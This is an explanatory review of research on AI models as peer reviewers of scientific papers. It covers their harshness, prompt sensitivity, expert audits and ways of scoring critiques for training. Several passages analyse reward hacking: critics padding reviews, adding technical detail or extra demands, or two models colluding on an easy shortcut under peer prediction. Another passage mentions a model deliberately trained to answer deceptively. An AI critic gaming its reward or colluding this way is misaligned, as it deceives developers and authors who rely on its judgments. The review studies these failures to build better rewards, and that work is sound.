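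Part of the reason is that faults look worse when the reader can't see the rest of the work. In a subset of 22 papers, Opus 4.6 favoured 82% in its original reviews. It favoured 36% when it read only the critiques, and 64% when it read each paper alongside its critique. Human reviews can have a similar mismatch. Guo cites Louis and colleagues (2026), who inferred scores from the text of human reviews and found that they differed from the scores the reviewers gave.

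The newer version's critiques were also harsher. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had written none of them, favoured acceptance based on more than a third of the Opus 4.6 critiques but only 1% of the Opus 5.5 critiques, a difference of 35 percentage points. Guo then rewrote every critique in a neutral style, keeping the technical content but dropping the evaluative language, and the difference fell to 24 points. So tone accounted for about a third of the original difference, and the objections themselves for the rest.

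Opus 5.5 raised a median of 27 objections per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the objections against the text of 30 papers and judged 83% of Opus 5.5's supported and 5% contradicted, compared with 87% and 8% for Opus 4.6. At those rates, each version makes roughly one contradicted objection per paper, but Opus 5.5 makes about 22 supported ones and Opus 4.6 about 10. Opus 5.5 seems to be harsher mainly because it reports more faults that have some basis in the paper. Its verdicts could still be wrong, because 22 supported objections could include three fatal flaws or none, and a critic that rejects a paper for many minor faults has misjudged their severity.

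Some AI reviewers are better at finding small faults than large ones. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, one system found fewer critical flaws and more minor ones than human reviewers at all three conferences tested. Such a reviewer would naturally write a long critique and then give a good score.

Some objections also seem to have little influence on the score. In Guo's data, complaints about limited scope were more common in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones, while the reverse was true of complaints about how a paper tested its method. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Ye and colleagues that AI reviewers are 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that the authors have already admitted. Yet when Guo deleted the authors' statements of limitations from 21 papers, the models' percentile placings moved by only about one point on average.

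Authors may have to address every fault a reviewer lists, even if the verdict is mild. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Heng Li, 2026) discusses a survey of authors at AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave every main-track submission an AI review. Respondents preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but they said the AI reviews' main weaknesses were poor big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive verbosity. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, so a trivial one can take nearly as much work as a serious one.

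A critic can also understate a fault by putting it in the wrong category. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) describes papers that the experimenters had weakened by leaving details of the method unexplained. The reviewing model sometimes flagged the gap but treated it as a presentation problem, even though it made the results harder to trust. Miscategorizing a fault can also overstate it, as when a critic unfamiliar with a field calls an accepted shortcut a serious error.

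### Changing the prompt

Instructions can change a model's scores substantially without improving its judgment. Zhu and colleagues compared three prompts. With example papers in the prompt, GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to 50% of submissions and a 5 or lower to 18%. Without them, it gave an 8 to 66% and a 5 or lower to only 3%. With a prompt for a tough evaluator, it gave an 8 to 7% and a 5 or lower to just 20%. The average score fell by about a point, but the scores became less informative because 73% of papers got a 6.

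The same instruction can also change one model's scores but not another's. Guo told both Opus versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that they should give a 3 or a 4 to only roughly the top 30%. Opus 5.5 still gave those scores to 12% of submissions, while Opus 4.6 went from 82% to 92%, further from the target. Replacing the long set of standing instructions in Anthropic's software with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's share to 57% and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings.

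Apparent familiarity with a paper may also make a model lenient. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 papers that ICLR had already decided on, and favoured all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. Guo expected it to favour about five, based on its other ratings. It also claimed to recognise 19 newer submissions, which all first appeared online months after its release, and favoured 15 of them. The false recognition may have raised the scores, or papers that resemble good published work may seem familiar.

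Guo tried a correction much like the one for harsh human reviewers. It ignores the verdicts of each Opus version and takes the 30% of papers that the version placed highest by percentile. The two versions then agreed on 46 or 47 of 56 papers, compared with 32 for their raw ratings, which was no better than chance. But the corrected verdicts matched the human reviewers' scores no better than the raw ones had.

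## How can the quality of a critique be measured?

Guo's correction changed where each model drew the line between good and bad papers, but left the critiques as they were. To improve critiques through training, developers need a way to score them, and in reinforcement learning that score is the reward. A measure that works on ordinary critiques can fail as a reward if a critic can raise its score without finding more real flaws. Suppose a scoring method overrates long critiques by half a point. An editor who uses it to choose the year's best reviewer will make only a few bad choices, but a developer who uses it to train a critic will get long critiques, because adding words is easier than finding another flaw.

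### Rating the whole review

Medical journals have long had rating scales for reviews. A standard one is the *Review Quality Instrument* (RQI), which Susan van Rooyen and colleagues published in 1999. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, it covers the importance of the research question, originality, method, presentation, constructiveness, evidence for the reviewer's comments, and interpretation of the results, plus a global rating. A rater scores each item from 1 to 5. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* used the RQI on 100 pairs of reviews and took the mean of the seven specific items as the overall score.

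No item measures whether the objections are true. The one about evidence comes closest, but a reviewer can quote a passage in support of a mistaken objection. The scale also favours breadth. The first item, as reproduced in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, is scored 1 if the reviewer did not discuss the importance of the research question at all and 5 if the reviewer discussed it extensively. A review that makes only one point, that a trial assigned patients to treatments by day of the week, might explain why this ruins the comparison and suggest a remedy. It might get 5 for evidence, 4 for constructiveness, 3 for method and 1 for everything else, an average of 2.3. A review that says something sensible under every heading but misses the flaw could average 4.

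*Development of ARCADIA*, which describes a later scale, defines a good review as one that helps editors decide fairly and helps authors improve the manuscript. A false objection does neither, but a rater has to check the manuscript to notice that the objection is false.

Raters also need practice to apply the RQI consistently. The two raters who scored the 100 pairs stopped after the first 20 to discuss their scores and resolve major discrepancies. This probably made them agree more, but two other raters might have settled on a different standard.

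### Longer reviews and kinder reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested ratings of this kind on a much larger scale at NeurIPS 2022. Their 7,740 volunteers gave 24,638 ratings to 9,870 reviews. The volunteers were the papers' authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewers), along with outside experts. They rated each review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and also rated it on four criteria adapted from scales like the RQI: whether it showed understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback.

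Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews of ten papers and lengthened each without adding information. They copied in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in other sections, turned section headings into opening sentences, and wrote out answers that the reviewer had already given as multiple choice. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 people who had not seen the reviews to rate either an original or a lengthened version.

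The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points. If you picked one rating of each version at random, the padded one would be higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest effect was on coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Meta-reviewers showed a smaller bias than ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but only 124 took part, so the difference may be due to chance. The raters knew their answers had no consequences and might have read more carefully otherwise.

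Authors had a stronger bias, toward reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were of similar length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. Authors rated the rejecting review 1.4 points lower on average. They know their papers well and may have noticed mistakes in the reviews that others missed, but those mistakes would have to be much more common in rejecting reviews to explain the gap. A critic trained on authors' ratings could raise its reward just by recommending acceptance.

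The raters also disagreed a good deal. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither scored them equally, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. The equivalent rate for people judging papers at NeurIPS 2016 was 25% to 30%, so reviews seem about as hard to judge as papers.

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for paper scores. By their estimates, only about a third of the variation in ratings by people other than the authors reflects a quality of the review that all raters perceive. The rest is general leniency and personal opinion. Averaging six independent ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.75, but it would not help with padding, because many raters share a liking for length and averaging cancels only errors that differ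 between raters.

These ratings do partly reflect whether a review identifies real flaws. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which reviewers read a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and editors rated their reviews. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer reported.

### Scoring each objection

Someone who only has to decide whether one objection is right has less reason to be swayed by the length of the review. There are three main ways to score objections separately. One can match them to the objections in a human review, check whether they identify an error planted in the work, or have an expert judge each one. The results can differ completely, as in this invented critique of a clinical trial with one planted error:

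| Objection | Matching to one human review | Planted-error key | Expert's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The randomisation was biased (planted) | No match | Correct | Real, serious |
| The analysis ignores patients who dropped out (already in the paper) | No match | Not scored | Real, serious |
| The trial should have included more hospitals | Match | Not scored | Real, minor |
| The sample-size calculation is wrong (it isn't) | No match | Not scored | False |

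Matching against the human reviewer's points gives credit only for the nitpick, because the reviewer happened to raise it. The planted-error key gives credit for one of the two serious flaws and doesn't detect the false objection. Only the expert's judgment distinguishes all the cases, but it costs the most.

### When are two objections the same?

Matching objections requires a rule for when two with different wording count as the same. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compares the objections of four AI review systems with those in the official reviews of 48 machine learning papers. A match is *exact* if fixing either problem would also fix the other, and *partial* if this holds in only one direction. Two objections are *related* if they concern different defects on a similar topic.

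Recall depends heavily on which matches are counted. On a sample of 219 matched pairs, Jin calculated a recall of 15% counting only exact matches, 33% counting partial matches too, and 41% counting related ones as well. Jin's main results count exact and partial matches. Two studies could therefore report very different recall for the same critic just because they count different kinds of matches.

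Language models did much of the matching, and Jin audited 684 of the pairs. Of the 56 errors, 33 (59%) were what Jin calls *scope inflation*, where one objection contains the other along with extra demands. For example, an official reviewer asks for more benchmarks, and the AI reviewer asks for more benchmarks, statistical tests and an error analysis. The matching system labeled this an exact match, but it should have been partial, because adding the benchmarks would satisfy the human reviewer but not the AI. Among pairs without scope inflation, the error rate was 1.3%.

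Calling a partial match exact doesn't change Jin's main recall figure, which counts both, but it would matter more in training. The critic gets full credit for the benchmarks, although nobody has checked whether the paper needs the statistical tests or the error analysis. A critic rewarded this way could learn to attach extra demands to every likely complaint, or to write objections as broad as "the evaluation is inadequate", which partly match almost any complaint about the experiments. Jin reduces the gain from this by limiting each objection to two matches. Scoring each demand in a compound objection separately would address the problem more directly.

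Jin also had a second model check the matches, using worked examples of common mistakes, which raised accuracy on new papers from 75.4% to 88.5%. High agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence that its labels are right. Two runs of the checker agreed on 96.9% of labels, so it must have made some of the same mistakes both times.

A match in topic also doesn't show that two reviewers agree on severity. In one of Jin's examples, a human reviewer made a moderate complaint that a paper had not formally validated the way it estimated its main metric. An AI reviewer raised the same issue as a fatal flaw, writing that the estimate did not approximate the quantity it was supposed to measure. Matching by topic counts this pair as a success, so Jin records severity separately on a four-level scale. The human and AI severity levels were the same in 38% of the 219 pairs. Agreement rises to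 66% if a difference of one level is allowed, except where either side said "fatal".

Another problem is that a critic can match more human objections just by raising more of its own. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the others. But across the study GPT-5 made a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for people. When Fichtl and colleagues limited every review to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer had raised for that paper, averaging over all possible selections, GPT-5's advantage largely disappeared. This correction removes the reward for volume, but it also lowers the score of a critic that adds a true objection no human raised.

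Matching can't distinguish a plausible objection from an invented one if neither has a match. Jin reports that, on one accepted paper, one system claimed that a proof was wrong and made up a counterexample, while another raised a plausible worry about whether the method would scale. Both objections counted as unmatched.

### Planted errors and expert judgment

An answer key of planted errors doesn't depend on what any reviewer noticed, but the test also needs controls without those errors, because a critic that makes the same accusation about every paper will sometimes be right. For example, a critic tested on both versions of `n_lists` should get credit for reporting the shared list in the faulty program only if it doesn't also report one in the correct program.

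Published papers used as controls can have real faults, so someone has to check whether the critic's objections to them are correct. Comparing the critic's responses to the same paper with and without a planted error helps, because both versions contain any original faults. The comparison shows whether the critic responds to the planted error, but not whether its other objections are right.

Experts can check every objection, as 45 scientists did in Kim and colleagues' study of reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. This works best when they judge separately whether an objection is true and how much it matters, since a single rating could give a true nitpick and an exaggerated serious flaw the same score. Experts can still be wrong, but they may agree more often about a narrow question than about a whole review. In Jin's audit of 200 unmatched objections, two annotators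 agreed on all but 19, and many of the objections were legitimate. If most were legitimate, some of that agreement would be due to chance.

### What AI judges reward

In RL training, a language model could rate the critiques instead of experts. Fichtl and colleagues gave GPT-5 a paper and one review at a time, and asked for an overall score from 1 to 7:

| Author of the review | ICLR 2026 | *Nature Communications* |
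|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Human reviewers | 3.5 | 4.6 |

GPT-5 wrote some of the reviews and also judged them, so it may have preferred its own style. It gave its own reviews 5 out of 5 on understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness for every paper. Even without bias, a judge that gives all of a critic's reviews the top mark is useless for training that critic, because the scores don't distinguish its better reviews from its worse ones.

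Self-preference doesn't explain the high scores for Qwen3, a model from Alibaba. The judge scored its reviews of ICLR papers more than two points above the human ones. But Qwen3's reviews gave accepted papers an average of 7.95 and rejected ones 7.86, so its ratings barely reflected which papers people had thought better.

Fichtl and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that the judge rewards fluent, generic text. On a measure of how general or specific a text is, Qwen3's reviews were slightly more general than human ones and scored much higher. But Llama 4's reviews were also more general and scored no better than human ones, while GPT-5's were the most specific and scored highest. GPT-5 also referred to particular figures, sections and equations more often than people did, which is a good reason for a high score.

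An experiment that changes the reviews gives clearer evidence. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers and measured how the scores from a GPT-4o judge changed, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 |
| Delete every other sentence, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 |
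| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 |
| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.19 |
| Replace it with an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.72 |

The judge, GPT-4o, detected missing content, but it rated a review by a model given only the abstract above one by a person assigned the whole paper. GPT-4o is old, and newer judges may be less likely to make this mistake.

The same GPT-4o judge did well on an ordinary test of accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared its scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 reviews that students had written of one another's project proposals. The correlation was 0.54, the highest of any measure tested. Someone choosing a reward by its correlation with human grades would have picked this judge, and a critic trained on it could have raised its score by paraphrasing abstracts.

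*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) examines whether an AI judge can distinguish real analysis from writing that only looks like it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 3,563 reviews on how well their text supported their claims. The ratings had no detectable relation to the meta-reviews or to whether the conference accepted the reviewed papers. Those outcomes are themselves poor measures of review quality, so this doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. But a judge that assesses only the text of a review can't determine whether a well-argued objection is true of the paper.

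### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* is a way to reward reports when nobody has an answer key. According to Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Miller and colleagues introduced it in 2005. It pays people according to how well their reports help predict someone else's report about the same thing. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use for language models, the payment for report A, judged against report B, is

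payment = log P(B | A) − log P(B)

where P(B) is the probability of report B before seeing A, and P(B | A) is its probability afterwards. The payment is positive if A made B less surprising, zero if A was uninformative, and negative if A pointed the wrong way.

Suppose two critics read the same proofs, and 30% of the proofs have a gap. Each critic reports "gap" or "sound" and is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each then reports a gap in 34% of proofs. If the first critic reports a gap, the chance that the second does too rises from 34% to 74%. Using logarithms to base 2, the first critic's payments are:

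| | Second critic reports "gap" | Second critic reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| First critic reports "gap" | +1.11 | −1.32 |
| First critic reports "sound" | −1.32 | +0.39 |

Critics score more for agreeing on the rarer report, because it is harder to predict. If the other critic is honest, a critic that reads the proof and reports honestly averages 0.26 per proof. A sycophantic critic that calls every proof sound averages −0.19, and a contrarian one that always reports a gap averages −0.49.

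But suppose that both critics stop reading and report a gap whenever the paper is over 30 pages long, as 34% of papers are. They now always agree, and each earns an average of 0.63 per proof, more than twice what they earn by reporting honestly. Updating the probabilities to reflect their new behaviour raises the payment to 0.92. This can happen without the critics conspiring, because two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, could have the same bias from the start.

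*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that a payment rule can't guarantee that honest, careful grading pays best if the rule uses only the graders' reports and its designer doesn't know in advance how the graders' information is distributed. People grading essays, for example, can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, and can coordinate on those instead of quality.

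Lu and colleagues apply peer prediction to written reviews, scoring a review by how much it raises the probability a language model assigns to another review's text. Two reviews can resemble each other because they share a style, so a model first summarises both in a standard style. They can also resemble each other because both repeat the abstract, so one version includes the abstract when calculating the probability with and without the first review, and repeating it doesn't raise the score. On ICLR papers, human reviews scored highest, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

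Xu and colleagues developed this into a score for AI reviewers that resisted the manipulations in their experiment. Padding and rewording didn't significantly raise it, and when the score accounted for the abstract, reviews based only on the abstract scored 0.57 standard deviations lower. Its correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.48, slightly below the GPT-4o judge's. Several large models still outscored human reviewers, but human reviewers came first once Xu and colleagues also accounted for the strengths and weaknesses that authors had stated in their own papers. Each such correction removes one shared shortcut that the designers have thought of. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that if all the comparison reviews came from GPT-4o, the method might unfairly rank GPT-4o highest.

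Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction as a training reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that estimated the probabilities had only 135 million parameters. The result is encouraging for training without an answer key, but the task was to answer questions, most of which had a definite right answer, and their theorems don't cover collusion.

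For critics, peer prediction also shares a weakness with matching. It rewards an objection only for how much it helps predict other reports, so a critic who finds a serious flaw that nobody else reports earns nothing for it.

Gao and colleagues recommend using a few trusted checks. In their setting, students grade essays, and a teaching assistant grades a random sample of the same essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on the sampled essays and a fixed amount on the rest. A student who doesn't know which essays the assistant will grade has a reason to grade all of them carefully, whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues proved that this scheme needs fewer trusted checks than one that adds peer prediction, for every applicable peer-prediction method they knew of.

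## Do current AI reviewers find real flaws?

Scientists who have checked recent AI reviewers' objections found that most are real but a substantial minority are not. The most direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 objections to 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

### What the scientists found

For each paper, Kim and colleagues obtained the manuscript from before peer review and up to three of the reviews the journal later published. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscript. Each model could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, run programs, and search the web except for the publisher's sites. It could raise at most five objections and had to support each one with quotations.

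A scientist from the paper's subfield then judged whether each objection was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. A correct objection got a significance score of 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if the problem was marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. For objections that scored 1 or 2, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. After assessing all of a paper's objections, the scientist named its best and worst human reviewers.

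| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance of correct objections (0–2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one AI objection in six was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen from the top-rated human. But the AI reviewers' correct objections tended to be about more important issues. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant.

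The limit of five objections probably explains part of the AI reviewers' advantage in significance. Human reviews contained 8.8 objections on average and AI reviews 4.2. A reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the typos, which raises the average significance without finding any more flaws. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers, and it does restrict the total number of flaws they can report. The scientists gave top marks on all three questions 544 times to objections from top-rated humans and 259 times to objections from GPT-5.2. An author would therefore have got about twice as many excellent objections from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, but also more than three times as many that fell short.

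The scientists also compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of comparisons, and Claude's and Gemini's in just over 30%. They knew which reviews came from AI when they made this comparison, so their opinions of AI could have affected their answers.

### When one expert calls an objection false

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same objections independently. The two agreed on correctness for 85.8% of 908 objections, on evidence for 88.0% of those that both had assessed, and on significance for only 59.9%. Experts seem to agree much more easily on whether a fault exists than on how much it matters.

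Kappa for correctness was only 0.28. The scientists judged most objections correct, which lowers kappa, so Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels. It was 0.82. But the low kappa still matters for training. Together with the 85.8% observed agreement, it implies about 80% agreement by chance. If both scientists in a pair rejected objections equally often, each rejected about 11%, and the second confirmed only about a third of the first one's rejections.

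The averages in the table can still be roughly right, since a scientist who is too strict about one objection may be too lenient about another. But these errors don't cancel out in a reward for a single objection. If a developer penalised a critic whenever one expert rejected an objection, most of the penalties would be for objections that a second expert would have accepted.

### Objections that no human reviewer raised

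About a quarter of the AI objections (26.0%) matched nothing in the human reviews. Scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those that did match, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a match with a human review was almost no guide to whether an AI objection was correct. The unmatched objections were somewhat less likely to get the highest significance score (57.6% against 63.5%).

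One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a given human reviewer's points. Another human raised about the same share but made twice as many objections. Together, all three AI reviewers raised 46.3% of the human's points and commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0% of them. The higher percentage includes different criticisms of the same part. For example, one reviewer might criticize Figure 2 for lacking error bars and another for its colours.

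The AI reviewers' objections overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did. When Kim and colleagues paired objections from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same criticism, compared with 3.1% for two human reviews. The human reviews contained more objections, which creates more unrelated pairs and exaggerates the contrast. Even so, at those rates a typical AI objection had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI's review, while a typical human objection had about 0.3 in another human's. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would. Agreement between two AI reviewers is also weaker evidence that an objection is true than agreement between two people, because the AI reviewers may share a misconception.

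### Field norms and missed passages

The scientists left 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that a reviewer didn't know the norms of the paper's field. For instance, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave too little detail about its analysis for outsiders to reproduce the result. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that they stay inside CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, and that nobody expects authors to publish them. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

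In 37 comments, the scientist pointed out that the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality in China for ignoring climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution, but the paper corrected for this with an equation and eight lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues blame these errors on how the systems handle long material. When a model runs out of room for everything it has read, it replaces some of it with a summary, which can omit the relevant passage.

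These mistakes need different remedies. A second reader can refute the air-quality objection by finding the passage, but can't refute the physics objection from the paper alone, because that requires knowing how particle physicists publish.

The 132 comments about the AI reviewers' strengths mostly praised work that people tend to skip. Statistical and methodological rigour came up 45 times, and reading the authors' code came up 28 times. In a paper that used a neural network to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main equation and the written algorithm disagreed, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist judging this objection said they don't regularly check code because it takes too much time.

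### Replacing the scientists with an AI judge

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model is impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which uses 78 papers and an AI judge. Its precision is stricter than usual because an objection must be correct, significant and well evidenced to count. Its recall covers only the human objections that two annotators gave top marks on all three questions, and is the share of these that the AI reviewer also raises. The last column below repeats the scientists' own figures for the three models they assessed.

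| Model | Precision, by the AI judge | Recall | Top marks from scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 50.2% |

The precision column and the last column are meant to measure nearly the same thing, but the AI judge scored two of the models much higher than the scientists did. Its figure was about 29 points higher for GPT-5.2 and about 22 points higher for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 3 points higher for Gemini 3.0 Pro. In a separate test, the AI judges had agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with one another. That test can miss a bias, because a judge whose errors all favour one kind of objection can have the same agreement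 rate as a judge whose errors cancel out. Kim and colleagues report that the AI judges were too lenient toward technically detailed objections, which might explain the gap. A critic trained on such a judge could raise its reward by adding technical detail.

A human reviewer might not do much better than 39% recall, given how little human reviews overlap. The limit of five objections also lowers recall. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 raise up to fifteen, its average rose from 3.6 to 7.4 objections per paper, and its recall rose to 42.3% with no loss of precision.

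More objections don't always help this much. OpenAIReview, a public reviewing tool that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, raised 18.6 objections per paper, with 41.0% recall and 57.6% precision. Kim and colleagues' own system, using the same model with the five-objection limit, raised a quarter as many objections and had almost the same recall, with 71.5% precision.

### Planted errors and clean controls

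Zubeldia and colleagues measured how many known errors AI reviewers find. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. Each paper had a clean copy and three altered ones. An altered copy normally contained four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Together, the altered copies contained 357 errors.

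The errors had three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a figure whose second decimal place differs between the abstract and the main text, a clear one might be two swapped digits, and a blatant one might be a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. The reviewers worked from either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt with instructions for checking each kind of claim.

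| Reviewer | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | short | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | long | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | long | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | short | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | long | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | short | 28.8% | 34.4% |
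| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | long | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | its own | 40.7% | – |
| OpenReviewer-8B | its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewing system, Skepthical, from several companies' models. Skepthical and the two best single-company setups found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors. The *BMJ*'s human reviewers caught about a third of major errors, but those were flaws in the design and reporting of trials, so we can't conclude from these figures that AI is better than people at finding the same faults.

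With the short prompt, models missed many errors that they were able to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than four times as many errors in the machine learning papers with the long prompt as with the short one. Claude Code wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the astrophysics papers when it had the long prompt and none when it had the short one, although the same tools were available. It also never opened a cited paper. Skepthical, which has to open cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

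OpenReviewer-8B did very badly, although its developers had trained it on about 79,000 human reviews from machine learning conferences. Imitating them evidently didn't teach it to check a paper's equations and numbers. Its small size, 8 billion parameters, may also account for much of the failure.

On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were judged clearly false. The exceptions were two small open models, one of them OpenReviewer-8B, and the three single models that used the long prompt on machine learning papers, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Because the rate is a share of all flags, it can rise even when the number of false flags falls. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, 9 of them false. The rate rose from 9% to 13%, although someone who wrote a sound paper would prefer the long prompt.

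Objections about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematics objections in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Half of all the false objections were about mathematics. However, Skepthical's own mathematics checker determined which mathematics objections were false. Its mistakes could have inflated the percentages for mathematics, and Skepthical had an advantage because its mathematics objections had already passed the same kind of check.

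AI models also did most of the other judging. A person checked their matching of reviews to planted errors, but only for one paper, and didn't check the rulings on false flags. Some flags were ruled "ambiguous" and didn't count as false. So the low false-flag rates don't contradict the 14% to 18% of AI objections that the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found wrong or unclear.

### Did AI reviewers beat well-paid experts?

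King and Worthington, who studied the Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts, report a much larger advantage for AI. Claude Opus 4.8's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, scored better on every other measure and cited no invented sources. In the main comparison, Claude had the same instructions as the paid human reviewers and no tools.

The main judge, GPT-5.5, compared each pair of AI and human reviews twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was at first given only the two reviews. When it was later given the manuscript as well, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs, and chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments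 (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). They didn't know that one review in each pair came from AI.

A preference for longer reviews or for AI style doesn't seem to explain the result. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and also when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI style.

In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays other researchers' online criticisms that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that the editors may not have known the papers' fields well enough to compare the reviews, and that a model invented the areas of comparison. Dolan, however, describes those areas as the review service's own. Erz himself thinks AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts.

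The two studies partly measure different things, because Kim and colleagues singled out the best and worst human reviewers of each paper, while King and Worthington used whichever expert had reviewed it. An ordinary reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study would presumably fall between 79% and 92% correct, the same range as the three AI reviewers. The studies still conflict, since Kim and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers make false objections about as often as an ordinary expert, while King and Worthington found that an AI reviewer did so a third as often.

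Some of this might be because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.7 had slightly lower precision on PeerReview Bench than Opus 4.5, so a later version doesn't always make better objections.

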